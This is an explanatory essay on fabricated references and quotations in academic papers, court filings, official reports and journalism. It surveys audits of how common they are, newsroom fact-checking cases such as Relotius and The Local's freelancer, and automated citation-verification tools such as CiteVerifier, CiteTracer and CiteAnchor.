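Most affected papers have only one or two invented references. In the *Lancet* audit this was true of 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers, or 91%. *GhostCite* found only one invalid reference in nearly nine out of ten affected papers. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

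In one extreme case, Topaz and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 references they checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were invented. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. If editors removed only papers like this one, most invented references would stay in print.

Invented references are more common among less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues found that last-named authors on papers citing apparently invented works had 62.1% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central, than others in the same field and month. Small teams had higher rates than large ones. Among biomedical journals, the most influential tenth had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth markedly higher ones, but there was no clear trend in between.

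### What moderators, reviewers and editors miss

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 the invented share of their references was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators evidently reject many of the worst papers for other reasons. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv end up on the site.

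Journals also remove few invented references before publication. The same team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references remained. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are probably to real but unindexed works, which a journal would have no reason to remove.

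Grounded AI's experience seems to suggest the opposite. Its co-founder told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problems in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. The two findings are compatible if journals mostly reject the affected manuscripts and rarely correct the references in those they accept. The bioRxiv comparison includes only preprints that a journal later published, so it leaves out rejected papers. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, reported rejecting a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

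Reviewers seldom look for invented references. *GhostCite* surveyed 30 reviewers, and 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. Publishers also rarely make corrections after publication. By February 2026, they had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch.

### How far AI is to blame

The timing suggests that AI caused most of the increase. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and papers written with its help would have started to reach PubMed Central in large numbers from about mid-2024, when the rates began to climb steeply. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed 30 hallucinated references, all in the most recent part of the collection. At SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference in the study, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

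Zhao and colleagues also used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much AI-assisted writing each arXiv subfield contains. Subfields with more of it had more invented references. The correlation was 0.441, so AI-assisted writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation in invented references between subfields. The estimate is an indirect measure of AI use in finding references, since someone who uses a chatbot to polish an abstract may still find every reference by hand.

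None of this shows where a particular reference came from. In the *GhostCite* audit, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, there would still have been more than half as many affected papers in 2025. One incorrect title, for a 2020 paper on a method called AugMix, appears in 16 of the audited papers. The researchers traced it to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, where the "cite" button gives the wrong title.

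Authors can also cite an invented reference without using AI themselves. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and at least two papers cite it. Topaz and colleagues say another possible source is paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and that changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may have contributed to the rise.

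Authors sometimes confirm that a faulty reference came from a language model. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his preprints in a garbled reference, with the wrong journal and an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference.

### Court filings

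No comparable audit exists for courts, so the best evidence is a count of the cases that judges have noticed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world. He includes a decision when the court has found or implied that a party relied on content hallucinated by AI. He generally excludes decisions where only an opponent alleged this, but makes some exceptions where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. Most entries involve invented cases, but false quotations and other hallucinated arguments also count.

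The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology company. Between these counts, the database grew steadily by about five entries a day. This pace partly depends on how quickly Charlotin hears about decisions, some of which are old when he adds them.

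These numbers do not give a rate, because nobody has counted how many filings courts received or how many references they contained. One entry can also cover many inventions. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge ruled on them. Lawyers have a strong incentive to check their opponents' citations, so courts may catch a larger share than journals do.

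Hicks notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Large firms also make this mistake. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

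### Official reports

The evidence on reports by governments, international bodies and consultancies consists of individual cases that outsiders happened to find. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven studies cited in a White House commission's report on children's health did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Later that year, Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references.

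In the best-known consultancy case, the Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited nonexistent research and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model.

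## The journalist's view: find the person and ask how they know

Journalists check a source by tracing where it comes from. A real expert has an employer, a record of earlier work and some way of knowing what she claims, and a real document has an author and a place where it was first filed or published. A language model can write a convincing quotation in seconds, but a journalist cannot reach a speaker it invented. Journalists therefore contact the source independently, ask how that person knows, and find a second source that does not depend on the first.

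The main argument for this method is that one conversation can settle all four questions about a source. If a professor answers at her university office, she exists and is the person described. She can confirm whether she said the words in the article, and explain whether she ran the study she is discussing or only read about it. The method also works for spoken remarks and for experts who have published nothing, which catalogues don't cover.

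### What newsrooms require

Broadcasters and magazines have written this method into their rules. In *Section 03 Accuracy*, from an older edition of its guidelines, the BBC told staff to witness events themselves or talk to people with first-hand knowledge. It also told them to record research interviews where possible and to be reluctant to rely on a single source. PBS, the American public broadcaster, expects producers to know where each fact comes from and why that source is reliable. It generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources.

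A second source adds little if it depends on the first. Suppose each of two experts has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact. If they reached their conclusions separately, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if the second repeats the first, it is still 10%. News articles often repeat one another in this way. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s report on a staff writer who invented stories, describes a 2015 article about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman whose vase turned out to be a First World War shell. British newspapers had apparently reported that the shell was live when she called the police, and the magazine repeated the claim. When *Der Spiegel* later asked Rawlins, she said this was wrong.

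Some magazines also employ a separate fact-checker. Borel, in *Fact-checking 101*, describes the job as a second check by someone other than the writer or editor, found mainly at magazines. Cross (2025), a journalist, explains that checkers call the people in a story, go over their quotations and ask the writer for recordings and transcripts. According to The Open Notebook's *Surviving the Grind of Fact-Checking* (2014), *National Geographic* required writers to provide addresses and phone numbers for the people they mentioned, which would be hard to do for an expert invented by a chatbot.

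### Checking one quoted expert

In May 2025 two American newspapers distributed a summer supplement that quoted "Dr. Jennifer Campos, professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado". The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop* lists her among the supplement's made-up experts. A checker who received that quotation before publication could have taken five steps:

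1. Search the university's own staff directory, without following any link in the article. A missing name is a reason to keep checking, because directories can leave out retired or visiting staff.
2. Look for earlier work. A professor of leisure studies should have written something about leisure, or at least have given a talk or taught a course.
3. Find a phone number through the university. Anyone who invents an expert can also invent an email address for her.
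4. Talk to her live, ask how she knows what she told the reporter, and put a question that the article doesn't answer.
5. Read the quotation back and ask whether she said it, when and to whom. If she isn't sure, ask the writer for the recording.

The first two steps would probably have been enough for Campos. The later steps are for cases where a writer has attributed invented quotes to a real person. In 2024 *Outrider*, a non-profit publication, quoted Juliet Pinto as a professor of psychology at Pennsylvania State University. She is a professor of communications there, so a directory would have shown that something was wrong, but only Pinto could confirm whether she had given the interview. When an editor at another magazine wrote to her, she replied that she had not spoken to any reporter about the research in question.

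Live conversation has also exposed writers who didn't know their own material. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, published in October 2026, Tom Zeller Jr. describes a fluent pitch to *Undark*, the science magazine he runs, about the drafting of men with low IQ scores into the Vietnam War. The writer avoided a video meeting but eventually agreed to speak by voice, and clearly did not know what was in her own pitch. In June 2026, *Science* published an article by someone posing as the British freelance journalist Caroline Williams, and discovered the deception only three months later. Its editors and the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the impostor entirely by email. The article was accurate, so checking its facts would not have revealed who wrote it.

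### Leaving the page

The first two steps are examples of *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Stanford education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. One task was to compare a page from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small breakaway group. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable, but only five of the historians and five of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by features such as its logo and domain name, while the fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out who was behind it.

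Schools can teach this skill. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues tested 499 high-school students, some of whom had taken six 50-minute lessons in it. Those students became significantly better at judging online sources than students in comparison classes. But in both studies people judged websites, most of them run by real organisations, so the results don't measure how often lateral reading would catch an invented expert.

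Searching elsewhere can also mislead a reader when an invented quotation has been repeated. In June 2025 the technology site *WinBuzzer* published an article with an invented quotation from Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Its writer used the quotation again in July and August. A reader who searched for the words would have found three articles that seemed to confirm one another. The link in the first article led nowhere, which would have been a better clue.

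### The summer reading list

The supplement that quoted Campos is better known for its list of 15 summer books, ten of which did not exist. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) gives two examples, *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. Both authors are real, and the plots sound like theirs. According to CBS News, the last five books on the list were real, though none was new.

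Everyone involved seems to have relied on someone else to check the work. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI and had not verified its output. King Features, the Hearst company that sold the supplement to newspapers, later fired him, Fortune (2025) reported. Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Chicago Sun-Times*, did not review the supplement. Its spokesman told 404 Media that the company had wrongly assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

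The missing check would have taken a few minutes per book, since authors and publishers advertise new novels. Readers did it instead. Futurism (2025) reports that a book podcaster known as Tina Books posted the page on Instagram and that the novelist Rachael King circulated it on Bluesky. Min Jin Lee, another of the listed authors, then announced that she had not written, and never would write, a novel called *Nightshade Market*, according to PEN America (2025). Checking a library catalogue would have been less conclusive, because a forthcoming book may not be listed yet.

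### The staff who never worked at EFF

EFF has found both invented quotations from its real staff and invented staff. In a September 2025 post, it listed several articles that misquoted McSherry or its director of cybersecurity, Eva Galperin. It also found an article in the *Arabian Post* that quoted a privacy advocate called Linh Nguyen. Nobody at EFF remembered such a colleague, and EFF couldn't find anyone by that name in the field.

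The following June, EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months, including "Emma Rodriguez" and "Mikko Kopponen". EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published an article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director.

The site had evidently skipped the first step, because a look at EFF's staff page or one email to its press office would have exposed all six names. That check would not have caught the invented statements attributed to McSherry and Galperin, who do work there. To catch those, a journalist would have had to open the cited link or ask the speaker. *WinBuzzer*'s editor-in-chief, who wrote the articles, told EFF that he used AI tools for research and citations. He said he had been double-checking every source but "not to the required level".

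It is less clear how these quotations came about in other outlets. EFF says the cause could be AI or human sloppiness, and several of the publications never replied. The checks work the same way in either case.

### The freelancer investigated by The Local

The most detailed example of the method comes from The Local, an online magazine in Toronto. In September 2025 its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, asked freelancers for stories about private health care. A writer using the name Victoria Goldiee sent a promising pitch that quoted a well-known Toronto doctor, Danielle Martin. She said she had written for three Canadian publications. A web search found her articles in *The Guardian*, *Dwell* and elsewhere, and the magazine decided to commission the story.

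Hune-Brown searched for Goldiee's name together with those of the Canadian publications and found nothing. He messaged Martin, who said she had never heard of Goldiee. These two quick checks gave him good reason to doubt the pitch. When he then asked for samples, Goldiee sent a link to a newsletter published by *The Walrus*, which told him that she didn't write it. He also concluded from the pitch's formulaic wording that AI had probably written it, though nobody has confirmed that.

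Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in Goldiee's published work. Two designers and an architect quoted in a *Dwell* article said, either directly or through representatives, that they had not spoken to her. So did Elaine Sutherland, an emeritus professor quoted in the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland*. When Hune-Brown spoke to Goldiee by phone, she insisted that her personal assistant had interviewed Martin. She hung up when Hune-Brown mentioned Sutherland. *Dwell* retracted its article, and the Scottish journal removed its own and apologised.

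The invented quotations got past editors because they sounded right. Sutherland said hers was "the sort of thing I might say". The Scottish journal's editor said the quotations raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected from those people. A language model is built to produce likely text, so an editor who checks only whether a quotation is plausible will probably miss an invented one.

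Asking the speaker can fail for the same reason. Sally Augustin, also quoted in *Dwell*, found no trace of Goldiee in her inbox but couldn't be certain they had never talked. She was happy with the quotation because it sounded exactly like her. A checker who asked only "Are you comfortable with this?" would have approved it, so the fifth step includes asking when the speaker said it and to whom.

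Hune-Brown could not verify all of Goldiee's work. A publicist confirmed that one of her celebrity interviews had taken place, but Hune-Brown could not establish whether another, with a Korean production designer, was real. Her essay in *The Guardian* quoted nobody, so there was no one to call.

### Time, money and suspicion

One objection is that few newsrooms have the time or money to do all this. Cross allows a week or two for checking a magazine story. Borel told CMOS Shop Talk that online outlets publish far too many articles to hire outside checkers for them all. Even *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as if it were a quotation, as Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI in journalism*. The *Mississippi Free Press* began to suspect that a columnist was fake only when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline.

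Journalists who favour the method can reply that most of the work comes from checking everything. Hune-Brown spent weeks on Goldiee's past work, but he needed only a search and a message to discredit her pitch. An editor with half an hour could confirm that each named expert exists and contact the one the story depends on. That would miss some false quotations from real people, but it would have stopped Campos, Nguyen and the five EFF experts.

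Checking also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get work. Brendan Maher, an editor at *Nature*, told Zeller that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, raises the same worry about editors whose job includes giving new and underrepresented writers a chance. A short video call is probably the fairest check, because a beginner can explain her idea without having published anything. Relying on past articles favours established writers, and it wrongly favoured Goldiee.

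### Why Der Spiegel's checkers missed Relotius

A more serious objection is that thorough checking has failed against a determined human. Claas Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for *Der Spiegel* and its website, and won about 40 journalism prizes over his career. The magazine's documentation department had about 80 people, roughly 50 of whom verified articles before publication. Yet Brigitte Fehrle, who sat on the three-member commission that investigated the case, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that nearly all his articles contained errors or outright inventions.

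The commission found that the checkers had tested facts but had largely taken the reporter's word for what he saw and heard. Their rules required less verification for descriptions of places and people in long reportage. One documentalist, with a half-time assistant, handled every article from Relotius's desk, whatever the subject. Relotius pointed him to minor doubts and told him not to check other details, saying they came from local police. When a colleague, Juan Moreno, raised the alarm in November 2018, the documentalist replied that beyond the normal checks he had to believe the author.

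Moreno exposed the fraud by finding the people in Relotius's reporting. The two had co-written an article about migrants and an armed militia on the US-Mexico border. Moreno noticed that a man Relotius called "Jaeger" appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof. Moreno drove some 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona and showed a photograph of Relotius to the militia's leader, Tim Foley, who said he didn't know him. Maloof said the same and showed on camera that his hands did not have the tattoos Relotius had described.

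His editors were still unconvinced, because Relotius produced an email, apparently from Foley's wife, that he had altered to suggest he had met Foley. Moreno showed how easy such a forgery was by having a friend register an address one digit away from that of another supposed militiaman and send the newsroom an absurd message. Relotius confessed in mid-December, on the day the magazine opened his email account and found the original. Meanwhile, two weeks after Moreno's first warning, *Der Spiegel* had printed a cover story with scenes by Relotius from a Pacific island he had never visited.

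The commission pointed out that an editor could have contacted Maloof through Instagram or phoned the photographer who took his picture. The case shows the value of contacting people independently, but also that a newsroom can have the evidence and refuse to act on it. In 2017 a crew from the magazine's television arm found the boy at the centre of another Relotius story and noticed his account didn't match it. They let the matter drop, partly because they assumed the documentation department had checked the article.

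The commission recommended that reporters keep contact details for the people in their stories and find two independent sources for important factual claims. It also proposed a weekly lottery in which staff would pick a page at random and checkers would ask the story's writer for notes, recordings and the phone numbers or profiles of the people in it. If an issue contains 50 stories, each equally likely to be chosen, a single invented story has only a 2% chance of being checked. A writer who invented 60 stories would have about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of never having one checked. A lottery therefore works much better against a habitual fabricator than against a freelancer who pastes in one chatbot quotation.

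*Der Spiegel* adopted stricter rules on research and documentation. Fehrle wrote three years after the scandal that another such case was practically impossible if staff followed the rules, though a pessimist might say only that faking had become much harder. Most writers who pass on a chatbot's inventions probably take far less trouble than Relotius did, so ordinary checks should catch the inventions more easily, unless someone has created a fake persona to pass those checks.

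### How much does newsroom checking catch?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of invented sources newsroom checking catches. Digiday cites a 2008 University of Hamburg paper that counted 1,153 corrections by the documentation department in one issue of *Der Spiegel*, but that count doesn't show how many errors remained or whether any of them involved an invented person.

Surveys of newspaper accuracy have a different blind spot. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported that 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. This method relies on the people quoted to report errors, so it can detect a misquotation but not an invented expert.

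Published scandals don't show how often checkers catch fabrications either, since newsrooms rarely announce the ones they stop before publication. To measure this, researchers would have to put invented experts and false quotations into test articles, give the articles to working checkers under normal deadlines, and count how many fabrications the checkers found.

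## The bibliographer's view: look the reference up

Checking a book or a paper is often easier than checking a person, because publishing leaves records. A publisher gives a book an ISBN, lists it for sale and sends copies to libraries, where cataloguers write their own descriptions of it. A journal article appears in the issue's table of contents, on the publisher's website and in the indexes that researchers search. An invented work should appear in none of these places, so a bibliographer looks for a record and, if there is one, compares it with the reference.

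Looking up a reference requires no judgement about its content. A program, or a person who has never studied chemistry, can establish that a chemistry paper doesn't exist. A lookup can cost less than a cent, which has let teams audit around a hundred million references at a time. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search or read the record.

### Catalogues and identifiers

A library catalogue gives each work's author, title, publisher, date and edition. Many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of every new book with the national library, and most have a national bibliography or are compiling one. Cataloguers normally work from the book itself, so their records don't depend on whoever wrote the reference.

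Identifiers make the search faster. Publishers have given books an ISBN since about 1970. The current version has 13 digits, and the last is a check digit. In a valid ISBN, the digits multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 add up to a multiple of 10. The first twelve digits of 978-0-306-40615-7 give 93, so the last has to be 7. A made-up ISBN still has a one-in-ten chance of passing this test, and one that passes may belong to a different book.

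A DOI leads to better evidence. The publisher registers it with an agency such as Crossref and supplies the article's title, authors and journal, which a checker can compare with the reference.

### False references before chatbots

In 1887 a Czech doctor named Hlava published a paper on dysentery called "O úplavici". According to Hektoen International (2019), a German abstract left out his name and listed "Uplavici", from the title, as the author. Scientists cited Dr. Uplavici for decades, and some reportedly corresponded with him. The entry for *O úplavici. Předběžné sdělení* in an online bibliography of medical history points to a correction by Clifford Dobell in 1938. The original journal would have given the right name, but presumably few of the people citing the paper had checked it there.

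Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, found a way to estimate how common such copying is. They examined 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found 196 misprints. Only 45 of these were different from one another, and one appeared 78 times. If the first author to make each misprint had consulted the original paper and everyone who repeated it had copied, the share who consulted the original would be:

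45 / 196 ≈ 23%

This is an upper limit, because people can also make new misprints while copying. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to 17–22%. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the work to twelve papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of their references from other papers' lists.

Critics replied that two people could make the same slip independently. The first paper put the chance of this at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number, which is far too low, because only 36 numbers differ from the right one in a single digit. The second paper used a more cautious estimate of one in 50. At that rate, a particular misprint should appear about four times among the 196, but it appeared 78 times, so copying is still by far the best explanation.

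Two other objections are stronger. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the original articles, 16 were errors in the citation index, not in the articles. Also, someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. ORI (2003), the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist who estimated that 50% of people who cite a paper have read it.

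References to real works often contain mistakes. Topaz and colleagues, quoted by CIDRAP, say that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. A wrong page number is therefore weak evidence that a work doesn't exist.

Wholly fictitious works also circulated before chatbots. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in 2000. Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, had a former colleague called Van de Geer and wanted to read the article. He found a journal with almost the right name, but it had started only in 2002, and the reference gave the volume as 163. The second author seemed to have published nothing else.

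The publisher Elsevier had made up the article to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing found 398 publications that cited it, nearly 90% of them conference papers. She concluded that conference organisers had sent out templates containing the sample reference and that some authors had forgotten to delete it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that the count had risen above 500.

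A fictitious work that people keep citing can acquire what looks like a catalogue record. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it "citation". Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with such an entry and 43 citations, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it pointed to a page that only cited the paper.

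Han, Manoharan and colleagues give the same warning in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*. They examined more than 3,200 papers and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. A careful checker therefore looks for a record of the work itself, such as the journal's page for the article, and ignores pages that only mention it.

### An automated audit, step by step

CiteVerifier, the program behind *GhostCite*, shows how software does this on a large scale. It tries the cheapest searches first and stops when it finds a match:

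1. It splits the reference into authors, title, journal or conference, and year.
2. It looks for the title in a cache of references it has already checked.
3. It searches a local copy of DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and then Google Scholar.
4. It searches the open web, which may turn up technical reports and very recent papers.
5. If nothing matches, the program may have split the reference in the wrong place. A language model reads the original text again, and the searches start over.
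6. It compares the title in the reference with the closest title it has found.

The language model in this process only reads the reference and doesn't judge whether the work exists. That was a sensible precaution, because when the researchers asked the 13 models in their test to judge 100 references directly, the models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

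For the last step, CiteVerifier uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A common way to convert this into a similarity ratio is:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

Many authors, for example, cite the AugMix paper under the wrong title. In lower case and without punctuation, the real title is "augmix a simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty", which has 76 characters including spaces. The wrong title omits "data processing" and adds "under data shift" at the end. That takes 16 deletions and 17 insertions, so the distance is 33. The wrong title has 77 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/77, or 0.57.

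| Title in the reference | Distance | Similarity | Result at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real title | 0 | 1.00 | Valid |
| "Improve" changed to "increase" | 5 | 0.94 | Valid |
| The wrong title in circulation | 33 | 0.57 | Flagged |

CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the similarity is above 0.9. In this example, it would accept a title that no paper has and flag a reference to a real paper. The threshold also allows fewer edits in shorter titles. Changing "you" to "we" in "Attention Is All You Need" takes three edits, but the title has 25 characters, so the similarity falls to 0.88.

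To justify the threshold, the researchers report that 0.4% of references in real papers have a similarity of 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references that models wrote. Because the models' references included many real ones, the second figure doesn't measure the share of fabrications that the program catches. The hand checks from the test of models are better evidence. Nearly all the flagged references that the researchers checked were invented, and all 400 of the accepted ones they checked were real.

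The researchers also checked 400 accepted references from their audit of published papers and found no invalid ones. But that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that would be some 16,000 undetected cases, more than 20 times the 739 that the audit found. The real number may be far smaller, but a sample of 400 is too small to establish that.

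### Checking every field

Some of the missed references probably combine a real title with invented authors, which a program that compares only titles would accept. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a program that also compares authors and journals. It scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines the scores:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

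A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial" and anything lower "likely hallucinated". A reference with a perfect title but entirely wrong authors and an unrelated journal scores 60, so it is rated "partial". The team ran the program on 100 references from NeurIPS papers that other checkers had confirmed as hallucinated. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. The 28 partial references averaged 93.6 for title but only 8.1 for authors, so a title check alone would probably have passed most of them.

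Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a program called CiteTracer that also reports which detail is wrong. It gives each reference one of 12 codes:

| Verdict | What the codes cover |
|---|---|
| Real (3 codes) | Exact match; difference in formatting; "et al." in place of some authors |
| Potential (3 codes) | Plausible variant of an author's name; non-academic source; minor detail that no database records |
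| Hallucinated (6 codes) | Wrong title, authors, journal or conference, year, identifier, or minor detail such as pages |

CiteTracer searches its cache, any links in the reference, eight bibliographic databases and finally the open web. Fixed rules then compare each field, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and standard abbreviations. Language models handle what the rules can't resolve, such as whether "Mike" and "Michael" are the same author. The "potential" verdict is useful because it flags a reference for an editor to check without implying that anyone invented the source.

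CiteTracer gave the right diagnosis for 97.1% of 2,450 synthetic references. Li and colleagues made these from real catalogue records, leaving some correct and changing one field in others, such as the year or an author. The test demands comparing details closely, but the search is easy because the records came from databases that CiteTracer searches, and the team preferred those with the most complete details. The team also required every unaltered record to be findable in a public source, so the test includes no real but uncatalogued works. Because most of the altered references still describe a real paper, the test measures how well CiteTracer matches a reference's details to a paper more than how well it detects papers that don't exist.

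A second test used 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had identified as fabricated. CiteTracer classified 929 of them (again 97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as potential. But the set contained only bad references, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The errors were also easier to spot, since the references the program caught had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each.

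Editors also need to see why a program has flagged a reference. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a program, released in October 2026, that returns the records it relied on. CiteAnchor first decides whether the reference is for a paper, a book or a web resource, and searches accordingly. It then marks each field as matching, conflicting or missing. If a database omits page numbers, it can't contradict the ones in the reference, so the program doesn't count the omission as an error.

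CiteAnchor also decides separately whether a reference is wrong and which work, if any, it was meant to describe. One reference gave the title of a real paper, "ATOM3D", but seven of the ten authors it listed were not among the paper's 13. CiteAnchor flagged the error and returned the correct record. Another reference, to a survey of efficient ways to deploy language models, had an identifier that led to a paper about search engines. Web pages repeated the reference, but no database had a record of the survey, so CiteAnchor flagged the reference and offered no replacement.

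The researchers tested CiteAnchor on 3,356 references, of which 467 were fabricated or had substantial errors. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its language model, CiteAnchor caught 378 of the 467 and wrongly flagged 54 of the other 2,889. The same model caught only 120 without looking anything up. This is good evidence for the bibliographer's view, although CiteAnchor's rules for weighing the records also contributed. The full run cost about $12, roughly a third of a cent per reference.

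Tong and colleagues had also established by hand which real work, if any, each of 423 faulty references described. CiteAnchor reached the right outcome for 74.7% of these. It proposed a source for only about two-thirds of the references that had one, but 95.2% of its proposals were correct.

This set is also easier than everyday checking in some ways. It contains 388 references to papers and only four to books. In 73% of cases where a real source existed, only the authors were wrong, so the title still led to the right paper. The people who labelled the references began with results from three databases that CiteAnchor uses. They could search elsewhere, but both they and the program were more likely to miss a work that was not in any of the three.

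### What catalogues cover badly

All these programs work best on recent papers in English, which publishers register in a standard form. Books are harder to check because a single book may have several editions, a different subtitle in another country and a reprint from a second publisher. Books from before about 1970 usually have no ISBN unless a publisher has reissued them. Chapters are harder still, because many catalogues describe only the whole volume, so a search for a chapter's title can fail even when the library has the book.

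Titles are also hard to match across languages. A Russian or Arabic title can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and an author may cite it only in translation. The similarity ratio between "O úplavici" and "About Dysentery" is below 0.15, so a program that compared them would treat them as unrelated works. National bibliographies help, but their coverage varies, and some countries don't have one.

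Government departments, charities and consultancies often publish reports only on their own websites, without an ISBN or a DOI, and may later remove them. Newspapers rarely register individual articles, and the headline in print can differ from the one online. Archives hold mostly unpublished material, and their guides usually list collections and boxes rather than individual letters. An automated audit is therefore most likely to make errors on sources cited by historians, lawyers and people who study local affairs.

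### Checking a book or an archival item by hand

Suppose an essay cites a chapter on dock strikes in Lagos from a 1974 collection. A checker should first look for the collection in a combined catalogue of many libraries and in the catalogue of the national library in the publisher's country. If searching for the title finds nothing, the checker should search for the editor's name, since the essay's author may have misremembered or translated the title. The book's table of contents will show whether the chapter is there, who wrote it and on which pages. If the contents aren't online, a librarian at a library that owns the book can usually look.

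Checking a complete list of publications gives a much firmer answer than a search that finds nothing. *GhostCite* describes a reference to a paper called "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 computing conference. After searches failed, the researchers checked the conference's full proceedings and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. A checker can do the same with a journal issue, a publisher's catalogue for a given year or a numbered series of reports.

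An archival reference normally names the archive, the collection, the box and the folder. To check a reference to a 1931 letter in box 57 of a trade unionist's papers, a checker can start with the archive's guide to the collection. If the collection has only 40 boxes, something is wrong, although the archive may have renumbered them. If box 57 exists, the guide may list its contents only as "correspondence, 1930–1934", which shows that the letter could exist but not that it does. Someone has to open the folder to find out, so the checker has to visit, request a scan or ask an archivist to look. Whoever cited the letter may also have a photograph of it.

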